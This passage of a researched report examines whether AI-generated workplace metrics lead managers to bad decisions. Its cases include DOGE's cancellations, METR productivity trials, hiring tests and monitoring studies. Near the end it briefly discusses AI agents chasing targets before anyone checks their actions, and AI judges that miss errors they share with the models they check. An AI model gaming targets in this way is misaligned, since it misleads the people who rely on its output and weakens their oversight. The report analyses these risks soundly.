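There is also no documented correction. The VA did reverse some cancellations, but Good Morning America's *VA begins reversing contract cancellations that support medical care, facilities* describes events of February 2025, before the tool existed, when the department was already cancelling hundreds of contracts without AI. Those early cancellations and the instructions to the model both indicate that officials had already decided to cut and used the tool to help them find enough contracts. The only clarifications in the instructions that dealt with past errors concerned contracts the model had failed to flag.

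### Humanities grants and ChatGPT

An apparently stronger example reached judgment in 2026. In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants worth over $100 million. Two DOGE officials had used ChatGPT to review grants, asking of each one, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). They wanted a yes or no and an explanation in under 120 characters, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*. One grant that officials labelled as DEI in this way was for an anthology of fiction about the Holocaust by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union.

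In May 2026 federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the humanities grant cancellations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no authority to make them. The government had argued that it was lawfully carrying out the president's priorities and that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" (Collins, 2026, *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*).

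The AI's labels, the cancellations and the court's correction are all on record in this case, but the labels probably did not cause the decision to cancel. Only about 40 grants from the previous administration survived, so a more accurate classifier could have saved few others unless officials were willing to keep them. According to SDNY Blog, the court found that officials relied heavily on ChatGPT to generate rationales, but they could have generated these after making the decision.

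AI may also have made these decisions worse by speeding them up. Lavingia said that nobody could have reviewed the VA's contracts by hand in 30 days. Without a tool, officials might have cancelled fewer contracts and grants, or they might have used an even cruder rule. DOGE could also produce bad figures without AI. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026), an audit of DOGE's published savings, found that DOGE had claimed $1.7 billion in savings from a military contract that the government had never ended.

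### Developers who felt faster

Many employers can't measure what AI saves, so they ask the people who use it. The best-known evidence for distrusting the answers is a trial that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran between February and June 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 software developers to list real tasks from projects they knew well, then allowed or barred AI at random for each of the 246 tasks.

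The developers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24 per cent, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20 per cent. In fact, tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI.

Becker and colleagues fixed the list of tasks before the coin flip because AI can raise measures of output without any more work getting done, a problem that also matters to managers. Earlier field studies had found gains of 14 to 51 per cent, but they counted lines of code, saved changes or submissions to a project. AI can raise those counts by making code wordier or by leading developers to split one job into several.

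The trial covered an unusual group. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, the projects had strict quality standards, and fewer than half the developers had used the main AI tool before. Becker and colleagues warned that the result did not rule out AI being useful elsewhere, or later models speeding up the same people.

It now looks as if later models did. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. These are the changes in task time when developers could use AI, as METR (2026) reported them:

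| Developers | Change in time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, from the original group | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, newly recruited | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the second trial probably understates the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for three of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 15 per cent of the total time, but if the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

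The 2025 trial therefore doesn't show that AI slows developers down now. It is unclear whether people still misjudge the benefit as badly, because METR knows of no other study that compared the same people's estimates with their measured times.

In early 2026 METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Someone who uses AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of two days is much faster, but might not have built it at all without AI. A manager who treats "hours saved" as hours the company can now do without would therefore be counting time that workers might never have spent.

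METR doubts even the lower numbers. Its own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed replied, so the survey may not represent technical workers in general.

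Counts of code have grown even faster than these estimates. In the second quarter of 2026, staff at the AI company Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implied a researcher's total output had more than doubled, if each line was as good and as concise as before, but others at METR disagree. Even on Kwa's reasoning, reading the eightfold rise as eight times the research would greatly overstate the gain, though the real gain is probably large.

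### What executives think AI has gained them

Managers hear their staff's impressions of AI, and finance chiefs also have their own. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing executives' impressions with company accounts. The researchers surveyed 734 financial executives near the end of 2025, asking how much AI had raised output per worker that year and how it had changed revenue and employment. They then calculated the productivity gain implied by the answers about revenue and employment. For example, if AI raised revenue by 1 per cent and the number of employees by 0.4 per cent, revenue per employee rose by about 0.6 per cent.

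The implied gain for 2025 was about 0.6 per cent on average. The executives' direct estimates were higher, and close to the 1.8 per cent implied by their expectations for 2026. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that the benefits are real but take time to turn into revenue because companies are still learning to use the technology, as happened with earlier kinds of computing. But the same executives forecast the 2026 figure, so the match could also mean that they were too optimistic both times. Neither number comes from audited accounts, because accounts don't show which sales resulted from AI.

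Large companies expected AI to make their decisions 3.1 per cent faster or more accurate in 2026, a bigger gain than they expected in anything else on the survey's list. But firms that called better decision-making an important reason for investing in AI showed no larger implied productivity gain than other firms, while those that wanted to improve products or reach customers did. This is only a hint, because better decisions may take longer to raise productivity, and a firm's reason for buying AI doesn't show what the AI did.

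Most executives report no large gains from AI so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries, and more than 80 per cent of firms reported that AI had affected neither productivity nor employment over the previous three years. Firms expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. In a PwC survey of 4,454 chief executives, reported by People Matters, 56 per cent had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI.

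People Matters also cites a survey of 5,000 white-collar workers in which 19 per cent of executives, but only 2 per cent of non-managers, said that AI saved them more than 12 hours a week. Both groups could be right, since executives spend their days differently. But if an executive who saves 12 hours a week wrongly assumes that 1,000 employees each do the same, she will think the company has freed the equivalent of 300 full-time jobs.

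Dashboards can also mislead managers. *The AI productivity illusion* (Mann, 2026) describes a software company that gave AI to 2,800 sales and marketing staff. Its dashboards then showed a 6 per cent productivity gain in some functions, but the share of deals it won stayed flat or fell. The dashboards counted messages and documents but not the time people spent checking them. Mann doesn't name the company, so readers can't verify the account, and he doesn't trace any particular decision to the 6 per cent figure.

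In an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives that Ivanova cites, 64 per cent said that the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. Only a quarter of AI projects had delivered the return that companies expected. These decisions seem to reflect management fashion more than misplaced trust in a figure.

### Why these cases can't give a failure rate

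Suppose that five of 1,000 companies publicly reverse a decision they based on an AI-related figure. Those five reversals could mean that 50 of the decisions were wrong (5 per cent), if one error in ten came to light, or that 500 were wrong (50 per cent), if only one in a hundred did.

Whether an error comes to light depends on who can notice it. The bank's staff could hear the phones ringing, and they had a union and a tribunal. ProPublica had a source who handed over the VA's code and contracts. The organisations that lost humanities grants could sue. An employee who misses a promotion because of a bad score usually has no such help, and her employer never finds out how she would have done in the job. Such errors matter most to the argument about AI metrics, but they are among the least likely to become public.

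Like the auditors of HR projects, journalists pay less attention to successes than to failures. Companies advertise some successes, as Klarna did for a year before it mentioned quality, but they choose which ones. Even a reversal doesn't prove that the original decision was wrong, since a company may abandon a sound plan to end a dispute. If a figure understates what AI can do, and a manager therefore keeps 45 people in jobs that the company no longer needs, journalists will probably never report the mistake.

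To estimate how often AI-related figures lead managers to wrong decisions, researchers would have to list the decisions before anyone knew the outcomes, and then follow all of them.

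## When does measurement improve management decisions?

Researchers have tracked the outcomes of thousands of hiring decisions, including those where nothing went wrong. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that gave their managers a computer-generated score for each job applicant. New employees stayed longer once managers had the score, and the managers who most often overruled it hired people who left sooner.

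### A hiring test that managers could overrule

The firms were filling low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Half of the employees who left did so within 99 days, after weeks of paid training, so the firms badly wanted people who would stay. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire about their skills, their personality and how they would handle situations at work. The questionnaire's supplier had compared earlier applicants' answers with their later performance, and used the results to rate each new applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could still hire whomever they preferred.

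The data covered nearly 266,000 hires, about two-thirds of them from before the test. The firms introduced it at different locations at different times, which let Hoffman and colleagues compare hiring with and without it. After adjusting for location, hiring date, local unemployment and other factors, they found that people hired with the test stayed just over 25 per cent longer and were 7.5 percentage points more likely to stay at least a year.

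They then looked at 445 managers who had the test. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant ahead of a yellow or green one. On average, managers made 22 per cent of the possible exceptions. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6 to 7 per cent less time. The test lengthened stays by about a quarter at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9 per cent where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

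Managers who overruled the test do not seem to have spotted something it missed. If they had, the people they chose should have stayed longer than the people they rejected. Hoffman and colleagues could check this because some rejected applicants were hired at the same place in a later month. Green and yellow applicants whom managers had initially passed over for a red one stayed 14 and 12 per cent longer than the red one did. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed 4 per cent longer, which could be due to chance. Managers also did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster workers. At the six firms that had figures for output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people.

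The records didn't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned her down would look as if she had overruled the test. The result held in months with at least as many green applicants as hires, when this was less likely to happen. Length of stay is also only a proxy for a good hire, though a sensible one because turnover was expensive for these firms. The test had no clear effect on output per hour.

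The result may not hold for complicated jobs. These employees worked alone on one main task, and the managers who hired them generally didn't supervise them afterwards, so the managers had little chance to learn from their hiring mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues cite other research that found managers' discretion over performance ratings valuable in a high-skilled service business. The firms had also chosen to buy the test, perhaps because they expected it to suit them.

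### The errors managers make without a metric

The 25 per cent gain also suggests how much these managers had been missing with interviews and résumés. They weren't unusual. Hoffman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a job test in retail lengthened employees' stays by about 12 per cent. They also cite psychologists' findings that interviewers are often overconfident about how well they read candidates, and a case study of elite professional firms in which shared leisure interests were among the most important influences on hiring. Judges make similar errors. In another study Hoffman and colleagues cite, an algorithm did better than judges at deciding which arrested people to detain before trial.

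AI metrics should therefore be compared with the judgement of managers, who may pick someone because they both like skiing. An AI score that favours polished writing is also biased, and whether it is worse depends on the size of each bias. Employers can at least test software for this bias by scoring two versions of the same document, as described earlier. That test is harder to run on a manager, who will probably remember the first version.

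Managers can also make poor decisions because they don't know what is going on in their own business. In *Does Management Matter* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues tested this by giving free consulting on management practices to randomly chosen plants at large Indian textile firms and comparing them with other plants. In the first year, the new practices raised productivity by 17 per cent through better quality, greater efficiency and smaller inventories. Within three years, the firms that received the advice had opened more plants.

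According to an earlier version of the paper, the plants began to use computers more because the practices involved collecting and analysing data, and better information about what was happening led owners to leave more decisions to middle managers. Measurement seems to have made it easier for these owners to trust their managers, though employers often treat it as a substitute for trust.

Bloom and colleagues concluded that the firms had not adopted these practices before mainly because they lacked information. Many had not known that the practices existed or how much difference they could make. Competition had not forced badly managed firms to close, so their owners had little warning that anything was wrong.

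The trial was small. IPA's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India* reports a sample of 17 firms, and the earlier version of the paper put the productivity gain at 11 per cent. The consultants introduced the practices as a package, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from measurement. Still, random selection makes it unlikely that the treated plants were better run to begin with. The trial is good evidence that managers can do much better when they measure more as part of a wider improvement in how they run a plant. It is weaker evidence for scoring individual employees, because figures on defects and stocks can help a manager fix a process without ranking anyone.

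### When monitoring workers pays off

Some monitoring of individuals is beneficial. In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013) studied 392 restaurants from five firms that adopted software to detect theft by staff. The restaurants adopted it at different times, probably for reasons largely unrelated to their performance, so the researchers could compare changes at restaurants with the software to changes at those that didn't have it yet.

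Theft fell and productivity rose when restaurants used IT to monitor staff. Washington University in St. Louis' *IT monitoring effective in deterring restaurant fraud* puts the increase in revenue at about 7 per cent, or $2,800 a week for a restaurant that takes $40,000 a week. The published abstract of *Cleaning House* attributes the improvement mainly to staff changing their behaviour, rather than to honest staff replacing dishonest ones. Revenue is closer to what a restaurant owner wants than most performance metrics are, although it isn't profit.

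Most monitoring does not produce gains like this. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined 73 samples totalling 17,512 people. The correlation between electronic monitoring and performance was 0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.12. If an employer monitored half of a group, a randomly chosen monitored worker would do better than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 53 per cent of the time. The correlation with stress was 0.19, so the monitored worker would be the more stressed of the two about 61 per cent of the time. The team's larger 2023 version of the study also found no clear gain in performance.

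Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) reached a similar result in a separate analysis, *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*. They combined 70 samples and found a correlation of −0.01 between monitoring and performance. Monitored workers were slightly more stressed and less satisfied. They were also slightly more likely to behave in ways that hurt their employer, such as wasting its resources, although employers often introduce monitoring to prevent such behaviour.

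These averages cover very different kinds of monitoring. In one laboratory study cited by Siegel and colleagues, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, and it is hard to know what that implies about a job someone has held for years. Siegel and colleagues think laboratory studies probably understate the effects of monitoring in real workplaces. They also mention airline captains who cut their fuel use, especially when they had a specific limit to meet. In two field studies described in *The Invisible Eye*, more frequent monitoring was associated with better performance, including higher call quality when assessments were closer together. But call quality was itself a score, so some of that improvement could have come from workers learning what the assessors liked.

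Ravid and colleagues also grouped the studies by the reason that employers or experimenters gave for the monitoring:

| Stated purpose of monitoring | Correlation with performance of main tasks |
|---|---|
| Administration or safety | 0.20 |
| Appraisal, loss prevention or profit | 0.08 |
| No stated purpose | −0.05 |

The confidence intervals overlap, so these differences could be due to chance. But they fit the restaurant results, where the software had a definite purpose. More invasive monitoring, such as tracking more things or giving workers less control, was associated with worse performance, although that finding is based on only six samples.

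Both meta-analyses measured workers' performance, not the quality of managers' decisions, but their findings are relevant to the decision to buy monitoring software. A manager who buys it expecting it to raise performance will, on average, be disappointed, and may also lose staff to stress.

### Good sellers who became poor managers

An accurate figure can still lead to poor decisions if managers use it for the wrong purpose. In *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, Benson, Li and Shue (2019) studied sales staff at 131 firms. The Peter Principle is the half-joking idea that organisations promote people until they reach a job they can't do. According to Fin24's *Why the wrong people often get promoted* (2019), the study covered 38,843 workers, of whom 1,553 became managers.

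Global Network for Advanced Management (2018), which describes an earlier version of the study, reports that a worker who sold twice as much as a colleague was 14 per cent more likely to become a manager. If 4 in 100 ordinary sellers were promoted, about 4.6 in 100 of those who sold twice as much would be. Firms therefore didn't promote on sales alone. But NBER's *The Peter Principle Isn't Just Real, It's Costly* (2018) reports that when the best sellers became managers, their new subordinates' sales tended to fall.

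The firms also recorded which salespeople shared sales with colleagues. Those who did so often were rarely top performers. Quartz's *Your hotshot coworker would be a terrible boss, and research proves it* reports that subordinates sold 30 per cent more under managers who had made twice as many joint sales before their promotion. This is a correlation, so promoting more collaborative salespeople might raise sales by less than that. Even so, it suggests that the firms could have chosen better managers by also considering joint sales.

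It is less clear whether the firms decided badly. In the working paper, Benson and colleagues allow that the prospect of promotion may make salespeople work hard enough to justify some weak managers. People also have less to argue about with a visible sales figure than with a boss's opinion. But firms can reward good sellers with commission and promote people who will manage well. It also isn't known whom the firms would have promoted without sales figures, and they might have chosen more collaborators or more of the boss's friends.

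A sales figure that is excellent for deciding on a commission could be a poor basis for choosing a manager. The hiring test worked partly because its supplier had built it from data on how people later performed in the job that applicants wanted. Benson and colleagues, by contrast, found that firms used performance in one job to fill a different one. Wonder's "value above replacement" has a similar weakness if it mostly reflects an employee's value in her current job.

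It also matters how people can change the figure. Restaurant staff could avoid suspicion mainly by not stealing, which is what the owner wanted. Applicants for the service jobs could give dishonest answers, but the algorithm was secret and few would have had much chance to learn which answers it favoured. An employee who is scored every month has much more time to experiment.

The good results also came from settings where researchers had an outcome separate from the metric, such as length of stay or a restaurant's revenue. An employer can use the same outcomes to discover that a metric isn't working. An AI-generated score could pass such a check too. But if its supplier has shown only that it agrees with human reviewers, the score may reproduce their mistakes, including those the hiring test helped managers avoid.

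### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

**Lower stakes.** In the incentive model described earlier, smaller bonuses work better when scores are distorted. Sales at MedTech Corp rose after it halved its query quota. Siegel and colleagues found signs that performance targets worsen the effects of monitoring on stress and satisfaction. Stakes can also be too low. The trade magazine Personnel Today describes research from 2012 in which monitoring was effective when employers tied it directly to rewards or consequences, but did not improve performance when its purpose was vague.

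Tomczak, Lanzo and Aguinis (2017) advise employers to use monitoring to help people learn rather than to deter them. That seems sensible, but Ravid and colleagues found only two studies of how monitoring for learning affects performance, too few to analyse. An employer that wants to lower the stakes would probably do better to make each point of a score count for less and avoid sharp cut-offs than to collect scores with no stated use.

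The promotion study supports using several measures, since joint sales contained information about future managers that individual sales did not. The experiments described earlier also support this, since people were less likely to mistake a metric for the goal when their pay depended on several measures. Neither shows how many measures are enough, and a manager with 12 measures can pick whichever one supports what she already wanted to do.

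Adding a manager's own judgement to a score helped in the earlier promotion example, but it is risky because the benefit depends on how much weight the judgement gets. The managers who overruled the hiring test seem to have given their own impressions too much weight. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms limit how often managers can overrule the test, especially those who do so often, or give managers more feedback on how their hires turn out. They did not test either remedy, and they warn that limits could demoralise managers and would be bad for those who do have useful information that the test misses.

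**Random checks.** The restaurant study is good evidence that people behave differently when they expect someone to notice misconduct, but its software monitored sales data continuously rather than sampling at random. The case for random checks on AI scores rests more on arithmetic. If an agent has manipulated 5 per cent of her calls, for instance by persuading friends to ring in, someone who listens to 20 random calls has a 64 per cent chance of hearing at least one manipulated call. With 50 calls, the chance is 92 per cent. The checker still has to recognise the manipulation, which may be hard if the friends are good actors.

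**Revising the metric.** There is little direct evidence on how well revising a metric works. Courty and Marschke's test for gaming, described earlier, could show an employer when a metric needs revising, but only if the employer has a separate outcome to compare it with. The supplier of the hiring test soon had such an outcome, because half of those who left did so within 99 days. An employer that scores analysts' reports might wait years to find out which reports were right. Each revision also makes it harder to compare scores from year to year.

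A right to challenge a score would give workers some control over how they are measured, which they seem to value. Ravid and colleagues found that people with more control over how and when an employer monitored them considered the monitoring fairer, with a correlation of 0.26. Openness about monitoring had a similar correlation with perceived fairness, at 0.22, and a stronger one with job satisfaction. These findings concern attitudes and don't show whether challenges make scores more accurate. There were also too few studies to show whether openness improved people's performance of their main tasks.

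Correcting a clerical mistake makes a score more accurate, but the Houston teachers had no way to find such mistakes. The hiring study suggests, however, that a challenge should not let a manager raise an employee's score just because he thinks she deserves more. He would then have the same freedom as the managers who overruled the hiring test, and he might use it as badly.

**Scores designed to resist gaming.** An employer can allow for gaming when it designs a score. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, describes a way to do this. An ordinary algorithm gives the most weight to whatever predicted best in past data, even if people can easily fake it. Their method also accounts for how hard each behaviour is to change, and relies less on those that are easy to change.

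Suppose a firm estimates salespeople's contributions from the calls they log and their repeat orders. Contributions have a variance of 1. The errors in the two measures are unrelated, with a variance of 1 for calls and 2 for repeat orders, so the firm gives calls twice the weight. The combined score has a correlation of 0.77 with contribution.

Once the score affects pay, some salespeople log calls they barely made, which adds 3 to the error variance for calls. Repeat orders are harder to fake, so their error variance stays the same. With the old weights, the correlation falls to 0.58. If the firm had expected this and given repeat orders twice the weight of calls, the correlation would be 0.65. It might be even higher, because salespeople would gain less from logging such calls.

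Björkegren and colleagues tested their method in a field experiment in Kenya, where people could earn money by changing how they used their phones. Rules that took this behaviour into account did better than standard ones. The method is meant to work even when people know the rule, so employers could explain a score to employees with less risk of gaming.

The size of the benefit at work is unknown, because changing how you use a phone for a small payment is different from gaming a performance review. The employer also has to know how hard each behaviour is to fake, and AI can change that quickly. A long, well-written report used to take an employee days, but with AI it can take much less time, so a scoring rule that treated length and polish as hard to fake would now need new weights.

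### EU rules in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act already bans some uses of AI at work, but its main duties for employers that use AI to evaluate staff do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that the Act's original prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025 and have been enforceable since 2 August 2026. One of them bans AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data such as their voice, except for medical or safety reasons. ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the Act treats AI used for promotion, dismissal and performance monitoring as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as human oversight, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Even then, the duties will cover systems already in use only if their design changes significantly,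 although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Data protection law already restricts important decisions that employers make about people by purely automated means. A 2024 directive on platform work, which covers workers such as food couriers, also gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put its rules on automated monitoring and decisions into national law.

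## Are AI metrics likely to do more harm than outsourcing and HR reorganisations did, or less?

An employer that finds an AI metric is doing harm can usually stop using it within days, whereas the Canadian government still uses its Phoenix payroll system more than ten years after it began paying people wrongly. One bad AI metric will therefore probably do less damage than one failed payroll reorganisation. The total damage could still be greater, because AI metrics are cheap enough for employers to adopt many of them, and some of their errors may never be discovered.

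### How the two compare

| | Outsourcing and HR reorganisations | AI metrics |
|---|---|---|
| When hidden costs appear | Within weeks at Phoenix, after years at Boeing | Within months for extra checking, perhaps never for a wrong promotion |
| Who bears them | Customers, patients, staff and shareholders | Mostly colleagues and the people scored |
| How long reversal takes | Often years | Days for the metric, longer for decisions based on it |
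| Whether those affected can challenge the figures | Seldom before the decision | In some workplaces |
| Whether firms adopt them for reputation | Plausible, with little direct evidence | Some signs of it |

Each entry rests on a few cases, so this is only a rough guide.

The best evidence on timing comes from a software company whose chief technology officer set engineers a target in June 2025 of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. The number of merged pull requests is an ordinary count of output, not an AI-generated metric, but AI makes it much easier to raise. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* followed 802 of the company's developers. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21.

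The developers don't seem to have gamed the target by splitting up their work, since the typical pull request got larger. But each reviewer now had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a human commented on in writing fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. AI reviewers took over much of the reviewing. A manager who watched only the number of merged pull requests would have missed these changes, although the company's own records showed them within months.

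It isn't clear that this left the company worse off. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. That measure would quickly reveal a serious error, but not code that gradually becomes harder to maintain, so some harm may still appear later.

Colleagues also lose time to "workslop", AI-generated work that looks good but is too thin to be useful. In a survey of 1,150 American employees reported by Fortune (2025), 40 per cent had come across it in the past month, and they said each piece took nearly two hours to deal with. AB magazine puts the cost at $186 per employee per month. But a scientist at BetterUp, the coaching company that ran the research with a Stanford laboratory, told the magazine that the work would have taken only about 20 minutes less to deal with if the sender hadn't used AI. If only the extra time counts, the cost falls to about $31. Even so, a metric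 that counts finished documents would reflect the time the sender saved but not the time the recipient lost.

Switching off a metric doesn't undo the decisions it influenced. Amazon could close its leaderboard with an announcement, but an employer that dismisses a good engineer because of a bad score may be unable to rehire her because she has taken another job. A metric can also stay in use after the decision to change it, as the old quota did in some branches of MedTech Corp.

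AI scores are in one respect easier to challenge than outsourcing or HR reorganisations were. An employee knows her own work, so she can often recognise an error if her employer shows her the records behind her score. Few of the people whom Phoenix later paid wrongly could have checked a forecast about pay advisers. Employers differ in whether they allow such challenges, even among British call centres.

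There is little evidence on reputation for either. The IBM survey of chief executives described earlier fits the theory of management fashion, but it covered technology in general, and a firm can buy AI to look modern without using it to score anyone's performance.

### Why AI metrics could do more harm

Outsourcing a factory's work takes contracts, lawyers and usually a board's approval, so several people have a chance to object. But a manager can start scoring reports with a language model in an afternoon. Scoring is also cheap, as the caption-writing experiment showed, so employers can score work that they used to leave to a supervisor's judgement. The savings give them a reason to adopt many more metrics and examine each one less carefully, though whether they will is conjecture.

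The harm from a bad score can also build up without anyone noticing. In the earlier promotion example, a firm that replaced its managers' judgement with a gamed score lost about £1,800 a year per promotion. If it promoted 100 people a year this way and they all stayed, it would lose almost £10 million over ten years. The loss from each promotion would be small, so auditors would have no obvious reason to investigate.

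Firms that buy scores from the same supplier may all misjudge the same people, whereas managers at different firms will often misjudge different ones. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used algorithms from pymetrics, which assessed applicants by how they played online games. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent were recommended for rejection from all ten, more than chance would produce. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of rejection everywhere to below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

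This doesn't seem to happen in all hiring. When Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, the rejections looked independent. They did not test whether the people pymetrics rejected would have been bad at the jobs, so some of the rejections its algorithms agreed on may have been correct.

Buying from different suppliers may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

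Models can become more alike as they become more useful. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten language models choose between pairs of invented job applicants before and after post-training, the later stage that makes a model follow instructions. Post-training raised the share of applicants whom every model turned down from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent. This was partly because the models got better at matching applicants' skills to the job. But they also became 3.6 per cent less likely to choose older applicants, a shift that appeared in eight of the ten models.

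These studies are about hiring, and the idea that performance scores would behave the same way is conjecture. If they did, the errors would be hard to detect by comparing firms. A company that outsources badly may notice that a competitor that kept the work in-house is doing better. If every call centre uses software that marks down workers with the same accent, none will look worse than the others.

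AI also makes it easier to produce whatever an employer scores. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a website where workers send a short written proposal and a price for each job. Before language models were common, workers who tailored their proposal to the job had usually put in more effort and were more likely to finish the job successfully. At that time, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on a site where most bids were between $30 and $250.

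After language models spread, how closely workers tailored their proposals no longer predicted whether they would finish the job. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, workers had put less effort into the more tailored ones. When Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which proposals contained no information about ability, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often.

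Employers made much worse choices, but wages fell by 5 per cent, which made up for the weaker workers and left employers very slightly better off. A firm that promotes the wrong analyst because of her AI-written reports probably wouldn't save on wages, because the job usually determines the salary.

Something similar may be happening inside firms. An employee quoted in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said their organisation's AI-generated code had grown from about 4 million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, a 45-fold increase. The employee could not say what the extra code was worth, and thought the count could serve as a warning sign but not as a way to manage performance. In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), developers who used AI often reported that they saved more changes and closed more tasks, but that their code passed its tests little more often. Employers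 may not know which work to discount, since 55 per cent of employees had passed off AI-generated material as their own, according to the University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*.

If software scores everyone's work, a company may decide it needs fewer middle managers, who often know the work well enough to spot a false figure. In INFORMS's *When Does Artificial Intelligence Trigger Employees to “Game the System”?* (2025), Samuele Murtinu argues that top managers seldom know how much AI should improve each team's output, so employees can do less while still looking productive. He compares this to Uber drivers who logged off together to push up prices. He presents no data of his own, and his argument doesn't show that middle managers would have caught the problem.

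Middle managers might make figures less honest. The online essay *Recursive Middle Manager Hell* draws on an earlier argument that only people at the top and bottom of an organisation are in touch with reality, while everyone in between tries to look good to the person above. If so, removing some layers could make figures more honest, although the essay suggests that chains of AI systems might develop the same problem. The hiring study in the previous section also found that managers who overruled a test usually did worse. It is therefore uncertain whether losing middle managers would lead to more false figures. But losing them would make a bad metric harder to withdraw, because the firm would have fewer people who could judge the work without it.

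### Why they could do less

Most of the reasons to expect less harm depend on employers checking their metrics, which AI makes easier. Boeing's accounts mixed the cost of managing suppliers with other overheads, so nobody could work it out from the totals alone. An AI-generated score often comes with the recording or document it was based on, so the employer can check the score against it or have another system do so.

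This can expose some gaming. MedTech Corp already had the records in which researchers later found many worthless queries, so it could have run the same check in the first month of the quota instead of waiting for complaints.

AI is worse at checking work that another AI produced. Kim and colleagues used models to judge other models' answers. A judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake, so it overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. An employee's AI-written report could contain a mistake that the employer's scoring software would be likely to make too. At the software company with the pull request target, AI had written about 90 per cent of pull requests by the end of the study, and AI reviewers checked 84 per cent of them.

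An employer can also test a score before relying on it, for example by running the software on reports its analysts wrote five years ago and checking whether the highest scorers went on to do well. This test costs little and harms nobody, and outsourcing a factory has no equivalent. It is imperfect because people wrote the old reports without AI and without knowing that software would score them. A trial on current work, in which scores don't affect pay, would solve the first problem but only partly solve the second.

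Shared software also makes errors easier to correct. If one call centre proves that a supplier's system scores workers lower for their accent, the supplier can fix it for every customer at once. Firms that had copied one another's outsourcing contracts would each have had to renegotiate their own.

### When AI agents have the targets

Some businesses may soon set targets for AI agents as well as for people. AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent can try many more ways to meet a target than an employee can, and it can act on them before anyone has checked them.

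The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a large-scale version of this problem in *What failure looks like* (2019). Someone trying to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can test different messages and keep the ones that work, but trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded. He argues that because machine learning is very good at trial and error, it will help people more with goals like the first than with goals like the second. Institutions already favour goals they can measure, and he expects AI to make them do so more.

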